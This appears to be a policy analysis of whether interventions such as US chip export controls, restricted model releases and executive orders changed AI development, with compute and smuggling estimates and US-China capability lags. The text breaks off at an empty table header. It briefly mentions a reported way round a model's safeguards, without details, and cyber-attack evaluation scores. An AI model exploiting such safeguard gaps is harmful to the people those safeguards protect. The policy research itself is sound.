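# Have Policy Interventions Changed the Course of AI Development? The Evidence So Far

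## What would count as shifting the course of AI development?

Artificial intelligence (AI) has advanced quickly since the late 2010s, and governments and companies have since tried to slow its development, steer it or make it safer. The United States has restricted the sale of advanced chips to China since 2022. Companies have held some models back from the public. An open letter in 2023 called for a pause, and the European Union and several American states have passed laws. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off foreigners' access to its two newest models. Each of these is a policy intervention, a decision by a government, a company or a group of them that aims to change how developers build, release or secure AI.

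Showing that people made these decisions is much easier than showing that the decisions changed anything. Several rich companies are building similar systems by similar methods. If a second company would have reached the same point soon after the first, stopping the first mattered less than it seemed to at the time. Officials who restrict chip sales need to know whether the restrictions keep a rival behind, and people who fear a catastrophe from AI need to know whether trying to slow it is wasted effort. Some philosophers claim that this century is unusually influential, but that claim would apply poorly to AI if its course were already fixed.

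In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022) collected the usual objections to slowing AI down, including that the same thing would happen a few years later anyway and that reckless developers would get there first if careful ones slowed down. She answered that people make real choices about technology, and that the economic forces against them are weaker than is commonly thought. She also suspected that people mistakenly treat any pressure above zero as irresistible and any rule that misses one project as worthless, when "things in the real world often come down to actual finite quantities." On that view, the useful question is how much an intervention changed, measured in chips, months or companies.

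### Counterfactuals and overdetermined outcomes

The effect of a policy is the difference between what happened and what would have happened without it. Nobody can observe the second, which is called the counterfactual. Philosophers have used the same idea to explain causation. An archived version of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* explains "Event c caused event e" as "If c had not occurred, e would not have occurred", and names David Lewis's 1973 theory as the best known of this kind. Epidemiologists and economists often take a broadly similar approach, according to the encyclopedia's current entry.

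The formula gives odd answers when two causes are each enough to produce an outcome. Suppose a traveller with an early train sets alarms for six o'clock on her phone and a bedside clock. Both ring and she wakes. If the phone had failed, the clock would have woken her, so by the formula the phone did not cause her to wake. By the same reasoning, neither did the clock. Her waking is overdetermined, meaning it has several causes, each sufficient to bring it about. She would have missed the train if both alarms had failed, but not if only one had.

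Suppose a woman sets her phone alarm for six and a clock for ten past. If the phone fails, she wakes ten minutes late, and whether that matters depends on when her train leaves. Two AI developers a few months apart are more like these alarms than like two set for the same time. A rule that binds only the leading developer may achieve very little, because another developer is only a few months behind, while the same rule applied to every developer might achieve a lot. So evidence that a narrow intervention failed is weak evidence that a broad one would fail.

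### Compute, models and the four levels of effect

Developers train a modern AI model by running a program that adjusts its parameters, the billions of numbers inside it, until the model does well on its training data. Compute is the computing power used to train and run models. Analysts usually measure the compute for a training run in total arithmetic operations. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI, estimates about 3.1 × 10²³ for OpenAI's GPT-3 (2020), 2.1 × 10²⁵ for GPT-4 (2023) and 5.0 × 10²⁶ for xAI's Grok 4 (2025). That is a 1,600-fold rise in five years, though Epoch marks the Grok 4 figure as speculative. Because chips differ, analysts measure stocks of them in H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would supply the same computing power.

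A frontier model is one at or near the highest capability reached at a given date. Most American frontier models stay on their owners' servers, where the owner can switch them off. Anyone can download the trained parameters of an open-weight model, and nobody can recall them afterward, so some of the interventions below cannot affect it.

Interventions can change four aspects of AI development. The first is inputs, meaning developers' chips, money and staff. The second is timing, or when someone builds or releases a system. The third is practices such as testing, security and disclosure. The fourth is the outcome, meaning what developers finally build, who builds it, and how it turns out.

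A change at one level, such as inputs, does not necessarily carry to the next. Epoch estimates that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 4.0 × 10²⁴ operations to train R1, released in January 2025, and that xAI used nearly ninety times as many to train Grok 3, released a month later. The two models scored almost the same on Epoch's scale of general capability, at 139.3 and 138.7. This is not a controlled comparison, because R1 worked through problems step by step before answering and the version of Grok 3 in the comparison did not. But a developer short of chips can look for substitutes for computing power, such as step-by-step reasoning. Timing can also shift without affecting what gets built, if the same companies build the same systems half a year later. And a company can test a model far more thoroughly and still release it, unchanged, on the day it had planned.

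Evidence is also scarcer for the later stages of AI development. Analysts can estimate stocks of chips, and release dates are public, but testing happens mostly inside companies. Nobody has yet seen where AI development will lead, so claims about that rest on inference from chips, releases and testing.

### A six-month delay, with invented numbers

Suppose the best AI gains one point a month on some scale, and at 100 points it can break into poorly protected computer networks without human help. Without any intervention, developers would reach 100 in January 2030. A rule holds all of them just below 100 until July. What happens next depends on how fast they progress after that.

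| Date | No rule | Rule, then the old pace | Rule, then double pace until they catch up |
|---|---|---|---|
| January 2030 | 100 | just under 100 | just under 100 |
| July 2030 | 106 | 100 | 100 |
| January 2031 | 112 | 106 | 112 |
| July 2031 | 118 | 112 | 118 |

Progress at double the old pace is plausible if the rule stopped only the last training run, while chip factories kept delivering and researchers kept finding better methods. The delay would then be gone by January 2031. At the old pace, everything afterwards would arrive six months late. If the rule had bound only the leading company, and a rival had been three months behind, the rival would have reached 100 first, in April 2030, and the delay would have been three months instead of six.

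A temporary delay can still have a lasting effect. Suppose 1,000 hospital networks have a weakness that such a system could exploit, and technicians start repairing 100 a month in January 2030. Without the rule, attackers could have the system while all 1,000 networks are open, but with the rule, only 400 are still open when the delay ends in July. Even if AI catches up completely by the following January, the other 600 will have avoided those attacks, so the rule will have affected the destination although its effect on timing has gone. If the technicians had spent the six months on something else, the delay would have protected nobody. The delay also has a downside, because the system could presumably have found and repaired weaknesses too, and nobody could use it for those six months.

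### Turning test scores into months

A single benchmark, or fixed set of test tasks, is a poor scale for measuring a real delay over long periods, because models eventually get nearly everything right and later progress no longer registers. Epoch AI's *Overview* explains that the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) avoids this problem by combining 41 benchmarks. Its statistical method comes from school testing, where examiners need to compare pupils who sat different papers. Results from models tested on several of the same benchmarks link those benchmarks together, and a model scores higher by doing well on harder ones.

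Epoch AI's *Methodology* sets out the formula. Each model has a capability C, and each benchmark has a difficulty D and a slope α:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When a model's capability C equals a benchmark's difficulty D, the model should score 50%. The slope sets how sharply the score rises around that point. WeirdML and ARC-AGI both have a difficulty of about 145, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21, so going from 20% to 80% takes a model about 35 points of capability on WeirdML and about 13 on ARC-AGI. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the test results alone, without using release dates or compute, and then fixes the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet (2024) at 130 and GPT-5 (2025) at 150.

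Epoch AI found that the frontier has risen by 14 points a year, or about one point every 26 days, since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models that reason at length before answering. Models without such reasoning gained 6 points a year. Thirteen reasoning models set a new record between September 2024 and August 2026, of which ten came from OpenAI, two from Google and one from Anthropic. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162.5 in June 2026, seven weeks after OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 161.7. Epoch treats scores within one point as equal when it measures gaps between countries, and by that rule the two models are tied.

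Differences in scores can be converted into a capability lag, the number of months by which one group's best model trails the best model anywhere. Epoch takes the trailing group's best score on a given day and counts back to the last day when the leader's best score was no higher. Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot, scored 157.3 on its release on 16 July 2026. American models first passed that score on 5 March, with GPT-5.4 Pro, so the lag was a little over four months. But the 90% interval for K3's score is about 154.7 to 159.7, which gives a lag of roughly three to five months, even before allowing for error in the American scores. An intervention that changed the lag by a month would be hard to detect in data like these.

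Points and months do not convert at a fixed rate either. Open-weight models have trailed closed ones by an average of four months, or 8 points, since January 2026, according to Epoch AI, but at the long-run pace 8 points would be nearly seven months. The lag also varies by ability. In cyber skills it is six to seven months, according to an October 2026 entry on Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* page.

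A point on the index may not represent the same gain in capability everywhere on the scale. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, compares the index to IQ, where the step from 115 to 130 is not really the same increment as the step from 85 to 100. Modelling assumptions set the size of the intervals, so the straight line of 14 points a year is less informative than it looks. This is a reason to prefer lags, which depend mostly on the order in which models reached a level. Lags still depend on the choice of benchmarks, and no public index covers models that companies keep to themselves. Google DeepMind, whose models the index ranks, funded the paper behind it, *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), and some of its researchers worked on the paper, though Epoch describes the index as its own independent product.

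### The interventions

The main attempts date from 2019 to 2026. The last column gives the level each one targeted, regardless of what it achieved.

| Intervention | Date | Who acted | Aim | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Staged release of GPT-2 (access in steps, smaller versions first) | February to November 2019 | OpenAI | Time to study misuse before full publication | Timing, practices |
| Chip export controls | From October 2022 | US government | Cut China off from advanced AI chips and the tools to make them | Inputs |
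| Open letter asking for a six-month pause | March 2023 | Future of Life Institute, a non-profit, and the signatories | Halt training of models more powerful than GPT-4 | Timing |
| Block on ChatGPT in Italy | March to April 2023 | Italian data protection authority | Compliance with privacy law | Practices |
| White House voluntary commitments | July 2023 | US government and, at first, seven companies | Testing before release, better security | Practices |
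| Seoul commitments | May 2024 | Sixteen companies, at a summit of governments | Published safety frameworks (rules on which dangers a company tests for and how it responds) | Practices |
| EU AI Act | In force from August 2024 | European Union | Legal duties on risk and documentation | Practices |
| State laws on frontier AI | September and December 2025 | California and New York | Published safety rules, reports of incidents | Practices |
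| Executive order on frontier models | 2 June 2026 | US president | Voluntary government testing before release | Practices, timing |
| Restricted release of Claude Mythos 5 | June 2026 | Anthropic | Keep a tool for finding software flaws away from hackers | Timing, practices |
| Cut-off of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 12 to 30 June 2026 | US Department of Commerce | Deny foreigners access after a report of a way round Fable 5's safeguards | Timing |
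| Limited rollout of GPT-5.6 | Mid-2026 | OpenAI, at the government's request | Vetted partners only | Timing |

The entries for 2026 overlap. According to a legal analysis on Mondaq, the June executive order asks developers for access to new frontier models up to 30 days before other trusted partners get them, down from 90 days in an earlier plan, and rules out any licensing requirement. A federal centre already had voluntary agreements with major developers to test models before release, and agencies may build on those evaluations in carrying out the order, according to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026). Ten days after the order, the government used export controls to take a released model away from its users. Anthropic could not reliably check customers' nationality, so it shut both models off for everyone, then restored access on 1 July, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*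 (2026).

None of the twelve interventions acts directly on how AI turns out, because nobody can legislate that, but several of the people behind them plainly had it in mind. The chip controls, for example, target inputs because the officials who designed them care about which country leads.

An intervention can also speed AI up, by design or by accident. The same executive order directs federal agencies to adopt advanced AI for cybersecurity faster, according to Morgan Lewis' *Executive Order Promotes Public-Private Cooperation on AI Innovation and Security* (2026), so it may slow releases while speeding adoption. Accidental effects are harder to trace. After the June cut-off, the European Commission said that the episode reinforced "Europe's need for technological sovereignty", according to the Hindustan Times' *In a first, Anthropic pulls two key AI models*. But the Commission had announced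 measures to reduce its dependence on foreign AI before the cut-off took effect, or at least in the same month, so the statement alone cannot show that the cut-off increased European investment. If it did, the cut-off gave Europe a lasting reason to build its own models, even though it kept a model off the market for under three weeks.

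## How much computing power have chip export controls kept from China?

Chinese companies obtain computing power by several routes, which makes the effect of American chip controls harder to measure even though chips can be counted. They import chips legally, buy Chinese-made chips, buy smuggled ones, and rent chips located in other countries (remote access). Each time the United States has narrowed one route, some of the demand has moved to another.

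### The thresholds, and the chips Nvidia built to pass under them

In October 2022 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the US Commerce Department office that licenses exports, barred sales to China of AI chips as capable as Nvidia's A100, released in 2020. The aim was to stop China from gathering enough chips to develop or run AI at scale, according to McGuire's *China's AI Chip Deficit*, a December 2025 paper for the Council on Foreign Relations.

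The 2022 rule restricted only chips that were fast both at arithmetic and at exchanging data with other chips. Data exchange matters because a large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips. Nvidia responded with the A800 and H800, which it could sell legally because they exchanged data more slowly than the A100 and H100, though they were about as fast at arithmetic. Chinese customers bought about 121,000 A800s and 116,000 H800s in a year, according to *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, an April 2026 study by ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology.

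BIS closed that gap in October 2023. Mondaq's *Higher Fences And An Increasingly Bigger Yard* explains that the agency replaced its test of how fast chips exchange data with one of performance density, roughly a chip's arithmetic speed divided by its area. It also widened the licence requirement to 43 countries to catch buyers who went through third parties. Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had only about 15% of the arithmetic speed of the H200, the best chip of the same generation, but it could read its memory very quickly. Reading memory is usually the slow step in inference (running a finished model for users), and according to ChinaTalk, the H20 is arguably better at inference than the H100. Nvidia sold China about 1.5 million H20s.

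Other rules aim at China's ability to make its own chips. Since 2019 the United States has worked with the Netherlands to keep the machines that print the finest circuits out of China, and the 2022 and 2023 rules covered more equipment. According to Epoch AI, the best mass-production process at SMIC, China's leading contract chipmaker, now fits 113 million transistors on a square millimetre, compared with 224 million for the process that Taiwan's TSMC will use to make Nvidia's new Rubin chips. In December 2024 BIS extended the controls to high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked memory that sits beside an AI processor and feeds it data. The rules took effect on 2 December, with compliance on some items delayed to the end of the month, according to the law firm Squire Patton Boggs' *The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) Issues Concurrent Rules*.

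### Washington reopens sales and Beijing turns them away

In April 2025 the Trump administration required a licence for the H20, which stopped its sale. The administration reversed this decision in July, but Chinese regulators then banned imports of the chip, ostensibly to help domestic suppliers. On 8 December 2025 the administration announced that it would also approve the H200, which has more than six times the H20's processing power. The Commerce Department set fairly strict licensing terms the next month, and China had received no H200s by April 2026, according to Feith's *AI and the American Dream* (2026), testimony to a US Senate committee.

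Kok, Yew and Ng (2026) report in *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* that in November Beijing was still withholding approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong, and that Nvidia had stopped shipping the chip to China although it held some export licences. So both the American and Chinese governments were restricting the same trade in the second half of 2025 and through 2026. Sales did not resume when the United States lifted its H20 ban, which suggests that by then either government's restrictions would have been enough to stop imports. McGuire says the Chinese refusal is almost certainly a bargaining tactic to get better chips. If he is right, the refusal is partly an effect of the American controls, and Beijing would presumably not have turned away chips that it could buy without limit.

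The administration also opened a gap in the controls by accident. In May 2025 it stopped enforcing the Biden-era AI Diffusion Rule, which had absorbed earlier restrictions on Chinese firms abroad. Feith says that for about a year, Chinese companies' subsidiaries in places such as Malaysia could apparently buy servers full of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H200. BIS issued guidance on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence.

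### Four routes and their totals

ChinaTalk tallied every route separately and attached a 90% range to each.

| Route | Central estimate (H100-equivalents) | 90% range | Largest unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal imports | 460,000 | 395,000–570,000 | A100 sales before October 2022 |
| Chinese-made chips | 904,000 | 560,000–1.1 million | Conversion to H100-equivalents |
| Smuggling | 452,000 | 194,000–1.35 million | Shipments nobody has detected |
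| Remote access | 1.03 million | 600,000–1.8 million | Who rents from foreign data centres |
| Total | 2.8 million | 1.8–4.8 million | |

That total was about an eighth of the 20 million H100-equivalents that Epoch AI counted worldwide. The demand-side half of ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* also arrived at 2.8 million, by adding up the work that Chinese AI systems do. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the second estimate depends on an assumed rate of chip use. It put the computing power needed for that work at about 558,000 H100-equivalents, then assumed that 20% of China's chips are working at any moment. A rate of 10% would have given 5.6 million and a rate of 30% would have given 1.9 million, and both are within the study's plausible range.

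Estimates of the computing power available to Chinese firms have risen since the spring. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, put it at 4.6 million H100-equivalents in 2026 and projected 8.8 million for 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian news report. The Hindustan Times, citing the same institute, reports that remote access supplied nearly a quarter of the 2026 total and smuggling a fifth. Much of the rise in the estimates reflects growth during the year, but part of it may come from different counting methods.

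### What China can make itself

Epoch AI estimates that Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, made about 800,000 of them in 2025 and will make about 1.5 million in 2026. Nvidia's figures are 4.5 million and 5.9 million, and each Nvidia chip is several times as powerful. Measured in H100-equivalents, Huawei's 2026 output would be 880,000 and Nvidia's 23 million, which puts Huawei at less than 4% of Nvidia's total. Using the high end of Epoch's interval for Huawei and the low end for Nvidia, the share would be 6%.

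Even that small share overstates what China could produce alone. A teardown of Huawei's best chip of 2025 found processors made by TSMC and memory from South Korea. TSMC illicitly produced nearly three million such processors for Huawei in 2023 and 2024, McGuire reports, and Huawei also stockpiled and smuggled foreign memory. Epoch expects 430,000 of Huawei's 2026 chips to use leftover South Korean memory or memory smuggled in 2025. Half of the year's output, about 750,000 chips, will use slower, ordinary memory because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is scarce. CXMT, China's largest memory maker, has begun to produce HBM3, which South Korean companies first shipped in 2022, but only a fifth of its output is usable, according to the Hindustan Times. Epoch expects that if Huawei had to rely on Chinese HBM alone, its output could stay around 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

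Converting to H100-equivalents also overstates the performance of Chinese chips. Based on its specifications, a Huawei Ascend 910C should have about three-quarters of the performance of an H100, but engineers at DeepSeek measured 60%, and Nvidia's software is more mature.

### Smuggling: how Epoch AI reached 660,000

Smugglers don't publish records, so every estimate of chip smuggling extrapolates from known cases. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) uses evidence from both the point where chips leave legal supply chains and the point where dealers sell them in China.

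Epoch listed the smuggling allegations from 2024 and 2025, which add up to about 282,000 H100-equivalents. Half of that total comes from one American prosecution, in which employees of the server maker Supermicro allegedly sent $2.5 billion of equipment to a front company that forwarded most of it to China. Another 111,000 come from allegations about Megaspeed, a Singaporean cloud company that had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, of which Nvidia could account for about 86,000 at Megaspeed's sites. Epoch lowered the total because some allegations may be false and some chips may never have reached China, then raised it to include smuggling that nobody has caught. Its middle guess, influenced by research on tax evasion and corporate fraud, was that investigators detect a quarter of the trade, with a range from about 10% to 80%.

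Multiplying 282,000 by 80% for accuracy and dividing by 25% for detection gives about 900,000. Epoch's median for this side is 530,000, presumably because Epoch also discounted individual cases. For example, its model allows for the possibility that none of the missing Megaspeed chips reached China. That seems less likely now than it did in April 2026, because the US government has since confirmed a criminal investigation of Megaspeed and put the company on its trade blacklist.

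For its other estimate, Epoch multiplied the number of Chinese dealers by the number of chips each handles. It assumed 38 to 150 dealers in 2024 and 20 to 200 in 2025, each handling 204 to 12,000 chips a year. It set a higher ceiling for the months of the H20 ban, when more than $1 billion of chips changed hands, according to the *Financial Times*. It then scaled up the result, assuming that about 82% of smuggled chips pass through dealers a reporter could find. This gave a median of 700,000 and an upper bound of 2.3 million.

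Epoch combined the two results, giving more weight to the first, and estimated 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, with a 90% interval from 290,000 to 1.6 million. Averaging narrows an interval, but errors cancel out only if they are independent. The two results draw on some of the same newspaper investigations and may count some of the same chips, so the true uncertainty is probably wider than this interval.

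Epoch had two earlier estimates to compare with its own. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) put the number for 2024 at about 140,000 chips, which it estimated was 10% of China's training capacity, with a range from 1% to 40%. ChinaTalk extended that figure into 2025.

| Smuggled H100-equivalents (90% range) | 2024 | 2025 | Both years |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS, as converted by Epoch AI | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | no estimate | no estimate |
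| ChinaTalk | 140,000, from CNAS | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) |
| Epoch AI | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

Two of these three estimates build on the one from CNAS. ChinaTalk started from the CNAS figure, and Epoch borrowed the CNAS model of the dealer market. ChinaTalk also counted every 2024 chip as a full H100, although some were weaker A100s. Epoch's 2025 number is higher partly because Epoch assumes more chips, about half of them Blackwells. All the figures change with each new case. News of the Supermicro prosecution alone raised ChinaTalk's 2025 median from 240,000 to 312,000.

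Two later studies point towards the upper half of Epoch's range. *Covert Compute* (Kondi, 2026) traced active channels through Chinese universities and through resale in Southeast Asia. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026), written for the chip research firm SemiAnalysis, estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips ended up in China. That is enough power for about 1.1 million H100s, if each needs about 1.4 kilowatts including its server and cooling. Blackwell chips would do more computation with the same power. However, this estimate runs into late 2026, a year beyond Epoch's.

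The public evidence from Nanos and colleagues is a mismatch in trade statistics. China reports 75 times as much server value arriving from Taiwan as Taiwan reports sending there. China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, so servers that pass through Malaysia would produce such a gap whether they were smuggled or legal. They infer that the servers contain AI chips from the price, because servers that China imports by way of Indonesia and Malaysia average $350,000 to $450,000 each. This is good evidence of some large-scale smuggling, but it does little to establish the total, which rests on data that the firm sells.

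### Buying ahead of the rules

Each rule has also left time for stockpiling. Nvidia's A800 and H800 were on legal sale for a year, and the H20 for longer, so Chinese companies could buy far more than they immediately needed. Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, are believed to hold large stocks of advanced Nvidia chips. Huawei stockpiled Samsung memory at the end of 2024, just as the HBM rule was introduced. That stock kept its production going through 2025, and Epoch expects it to run out during 2026.

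Stockpiles delay a rule's effect by a year or more, so early assessments underestimate it. Stockpiling also inflates sales in the months before a rule, so treating those sales as normal demand overstates how much computing power the rule kept from China. Between the H20's launch in 2024 and its ban in April 2025, Chinese buyers acquired almost $18 billion worth of H20s, equivalent to about 220,000 H100s. Nobody outside the companies knows how many of those chips were stockpiled.

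### Renting chips abroad

Until November 2026, Chinese companies could legally rent computing time on chips they were barred from buying. BIS had advised that selling computing time was not an export because the seller ships nothing to the customer, according to the law firm WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026). Tan's *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (2026) reports that the Shanghai company INF Tech rented about 2,300 Blackwell chips in Indonesia and that Tencent agreed to pay $1.2 billion to use 15,000 in Japan.

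ChinaTalk estimated in April 2026 that remote access was the largest of China's four routes to computing power. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published in November, uses a new model and estimates that China rents about 1.2 million H100-equivalents. That is a fifth of China's total computing power, but a third of the part that can train the most advanced models, because rented chips sit in bigger clusters. Sigrid Wang of Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that rented chips make up about 30% of the total.

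A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence to supply chips to any foreign data centre that gives a Chinese-owned company more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", or about 760 H100s. This measure multiplies a chip's speed by the number of bits in each number it handles. Operators who already serve such customers have 90 days to get a licence, according to the law firm Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). Shipments of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now need licences too.

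Within days, bankers responded by pausing a $480 million loan for a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, and at least two companies that build Nvidia servers suspended deliveries to Southeast Asia, Kok and colleagues report. BIS had separately declined to act on applications from ByteDance and Alibaba to put 1.12 million H200s in their own Southeast Asian data centres. Those chips would have roughly doubled the rented pool.

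How much computing power the rule denies China over time will depend on enforcement. The rule does not yet cover data centres inside the United States, and it exempts chips used only for "commercial recommender systems", which choose the next video or product a user sees. ByteDance runs one of the largest of these systems. ChinaTalk estimates that each additional tenth of the rented pool that the rule blocks will set back China's supply of frontier-grade compute by a little over a month by the end of 2028.

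### What would China have had without the controls?

Nvidia's sales before the rules are the best starting point for an estimate. McGuire puts China's share of the company's revenue then at 20% to 25%. Nvidia now says in its annual filing that it is "effectively foreclosed" from China's data-centre market, according to Tom's Hardware's *Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue this year*. If China had kept its old share while Nvidia's output grew rapidly, it would have received a great many chips.

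Nvidia made AI chips equivalent to roughly 12 million H100s in 2024 and 2025. In 2025 it made about 4.5 million chips, four-fifths of them Blackwells and the rest from the H100's generation. Counting each Blackwell as 2.5 H100s and each older chip as one gives 9.9 million H100-equivalents. In 2024 Nvidia made half as many chips, nearly all from the older generation, which adds about 2.25 million. This estimate counts H20s as full H100s because Nvidia would have had no reason to weaken them without the controls.

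However, China did get about 0.9 million H100-equivalents in those two years, including 0.22 million from H20s and 0.66 million from smuggled chips. Some Chinese companies rented chips only because they could not buy them, and others would have rented anyway to serve customers abroad, so the last two columns show the extremes for how to count rented chips.

| Assumed Chinese share of Nvidia's output | Chips bought without controls | Shortfall if renting replaced no purchases | Shortfall if renting replaced purchases one for one |
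|---|---|---|---|
| 12.5% | 1.5 million | 0.6 million | none |
| 20% | 2.4 million | 1.5 million | 0.5 million |
| 25% | 3.0 million | 2.1 million | 1.1 million |

The 12.5% row is based on capital spending. American cloud companies invest about seven times as much in AI data centres as their Chinese competitors, so China would have had about an eighth of the chips if they had been distributed in proportion to that spending. McGuire attributes the spending gap mainly to the controls themselves. If that is right, 12.5% is too low.

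Assuming a 20% share, the controls denied China between 0.5 and 1.5 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. China had about 3 million in total if Epoch's smuggling figure is used instead of ChinaTalk's, so the controls removed roughly a seventh to a third of what it would otherwise have had. Uncertainty about smuggling affects the estimate as much as the choice of share does. If smugglers moved 1.6 million, the top of Epoch's interval, the upper estimate falls from 1.5 million to about 0.6 million, before any allowance for renting.

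The calculation leaves out some effects. Without the controls, Chinese companies would probably have bought fewer domestic chips, which would make the true loss smaller. But Huawei could have kept using foreign memory and SMIC could have bought better machines, which would make it larger. Chips were also scarce for much of the period, so many of the extra chips for China would otherwise have gone to other buyers, probably American ones. The controls therefore widened the gap between the United States and China by more than they cut China's supply.

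Counting by arithmetic speed also overstates the loss for some uses. If an H20 runs models as well as an H100, the 1.5 million H20s alone gave China the equivalent of 1.5 million H100s for that purpose. Smuggled chips bring the total close to what China would have had with a 20% share. Up to 2025, then, the controls reduced China's capacity to train models much more than its capacity to run them.

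The controls keep more computing power from China each year, because the limits on legal sales have barely changed while Nvidia's chips have become several times more powerful. If China bought a fifth of Nvidia's 2026 output, it would get 4.6 million H100-equivalents, which is as much as the Institute for Progress estimates Chinese firms can use this year from every source. Beijing's refusal of the H200 accounts for some of the 2026 shortfall, but the United States never offered China the Blackwell and Rubin chips that make up most of Nvidia's output.

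### The case that the controls bite, and the case that they leak

People who want to keep the controls rely mainly on production figures. McGuire projected that even if Huawei made far more chips than anyone had reported, their total computing power would equal 5% of Nvidia's in 2025, 4% in 2026 and 2% in 2027. His extreme assumption for 2025 was 800,000 chips, twice the highest public estimate at the time, and Epoch now thinks Huawei made that many. He therefore underestimated Huawei's volume in his central case, but Huawei's share for 2026 is still under 4% by Epoch's estimate, because Nvidia grew too.

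The Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025) estimated that, without exports or smuggling, the United States would gain 21 to 49 times as much computing power as China from chips made in 2026. Unlimited H200 sales would have cut that to between 1.2 and 6.7 times. The institute expected Chinese companies to buy heavily, since Beijing had not yet restricted the H200, and McGuire modelled three million sales in 2026. Neither foresaw that Beijing would hold the chips at the border, so H200 sales have not reduced the American lead as they warned. Chinese executives have repeatedly named chips as their main constraint, and Tencent has said that the November rule will slow its next model.

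The other side points out that the production figures cover only a small part of China's computing power. Smuggled and rented chips, which the ban on sales did not stop, account for 1.5 million of ChinaTalk's 2.8 million H100-equivalents, or more than half of the total. Many of Huawei's own chips also contain processors from TSMC. The institute's ratio of 21 to 49 leaves all of this out. *Recursive Self-Denial*, a December 2026 note from Rhodium Group, a research firm that follows China's economy, compares the chips installed in the United States with everything Chinese firms can use and puts the 2027 gap at about six times.

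Rhodium also estimates that if the United States enforced its rules on smuggling and remote access and withdrew the H200 licences, the 2027 gap would double to twelve times. That implies China would have about half the computing power it otherwise would. By 2030 the gap could be between five and seventeen times, depending mostly on how fast China's own chip production grows. A more transactional policy that let Chinese firms rent computing power through American cloud companies would shrink the gap to between three and five times by 2030. Rhodium expects something in between, because Washington fears retaliation from Beijing and the White House's advisers keep changing.

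## Did the chip controls change the AI that Chinese companies built?

By the end of 2025, China had between a seventh and a third less computing power than it would have had without the controls. But developers short of chips can use them more efficiently, find other suppliers or learn from American models, so the shortage may not have changed Chinese AI. If it did, it could have delayed Chinese models, changed the kind of models Chinese companies build, or both.

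### How far behind are Chinese models?

American developers have made every frontier model since 2023, according to Epoch AI. Over that period Chinese models trailed by seven months on average, and the lag ranged from four to 14 months.

The US government's own testers reached a similar figure. In April 2026 the Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, or CAISI (2026), tested DeepSeek V4 Pro and placed it about eight months behind the frontier, roughly level with OpenAI's GPT-5. CAISI uses a method close to Epoch's, on a scale where 200 extra points triple the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, against 999 for Anthropic's Opus 4.6 and 1,260 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5, so GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task were more than ten times higher than V4 Pro's. In November 2025 CAISI had found that Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking was the best Chinese model up to then but still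 trailed the leading American models.

Other measures show almost no gap. In October 2026 Bloomberg Intelligence put the best Chinese model 3% behind on LiveBench, a public test, down from 9% in May and 15% earlier in the year, according to The Business Times' *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (2026). Kimi K3 beat Anthropic's Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol at front-end coding (building the visible part of websites) on Arena, where users vote between models' answers, according to Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). Abiri (2025) argues in *Mutually Assured Deregulation* that no country can hold a lead for long, citing a fall in the gap from 9% to 2% in thirteen months.

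Part of the disagreement comes from measuring the gap in percentages, which make it look small when both models get most answers right. In CAISI's tests, V4 got 97% on one set of competition mathematics problems and GPT-5.5 got 100%, so the two look nearly equal. But on PortBench, where a model has to rewrite a software tool in another programming language, V4 got 44% and GPT-5.5 got 78%.

The choice of tests matters too. On the benchmarks in DeepSeek's own technical report, V4 was about as good as American models released two months earlier. CAISI committed to its tests before seeing the results, and it included two that are not public, which developers cannot easily train on. V4 did much worse on both. But CAISI's result also depends on how it weights its tests. It gives equal weight to five fields, and in its tests of V4, cybersecurity and abstract reasoning each depend on a single benchmark.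 Those two benchmarks therefore count for far more than any one of the three mathematics tests, and V4 was weak on both. CAISI also belongs to the department that writes the chip rules, though it did check its set-up by reproducing DeepSeek's own score on a science test. The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* noted that CAISI showed a widening gap while an independent index from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis showed a steady one.

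The gap is especially wide in hacking. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that in a simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American models reached step 28.5. On 41 tasks that involved exploiting flaws in the Chrome browser's code, K3 never gained full control of the target, while the best American models did so on an average of 20.

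| Measure | Date | Chinese model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
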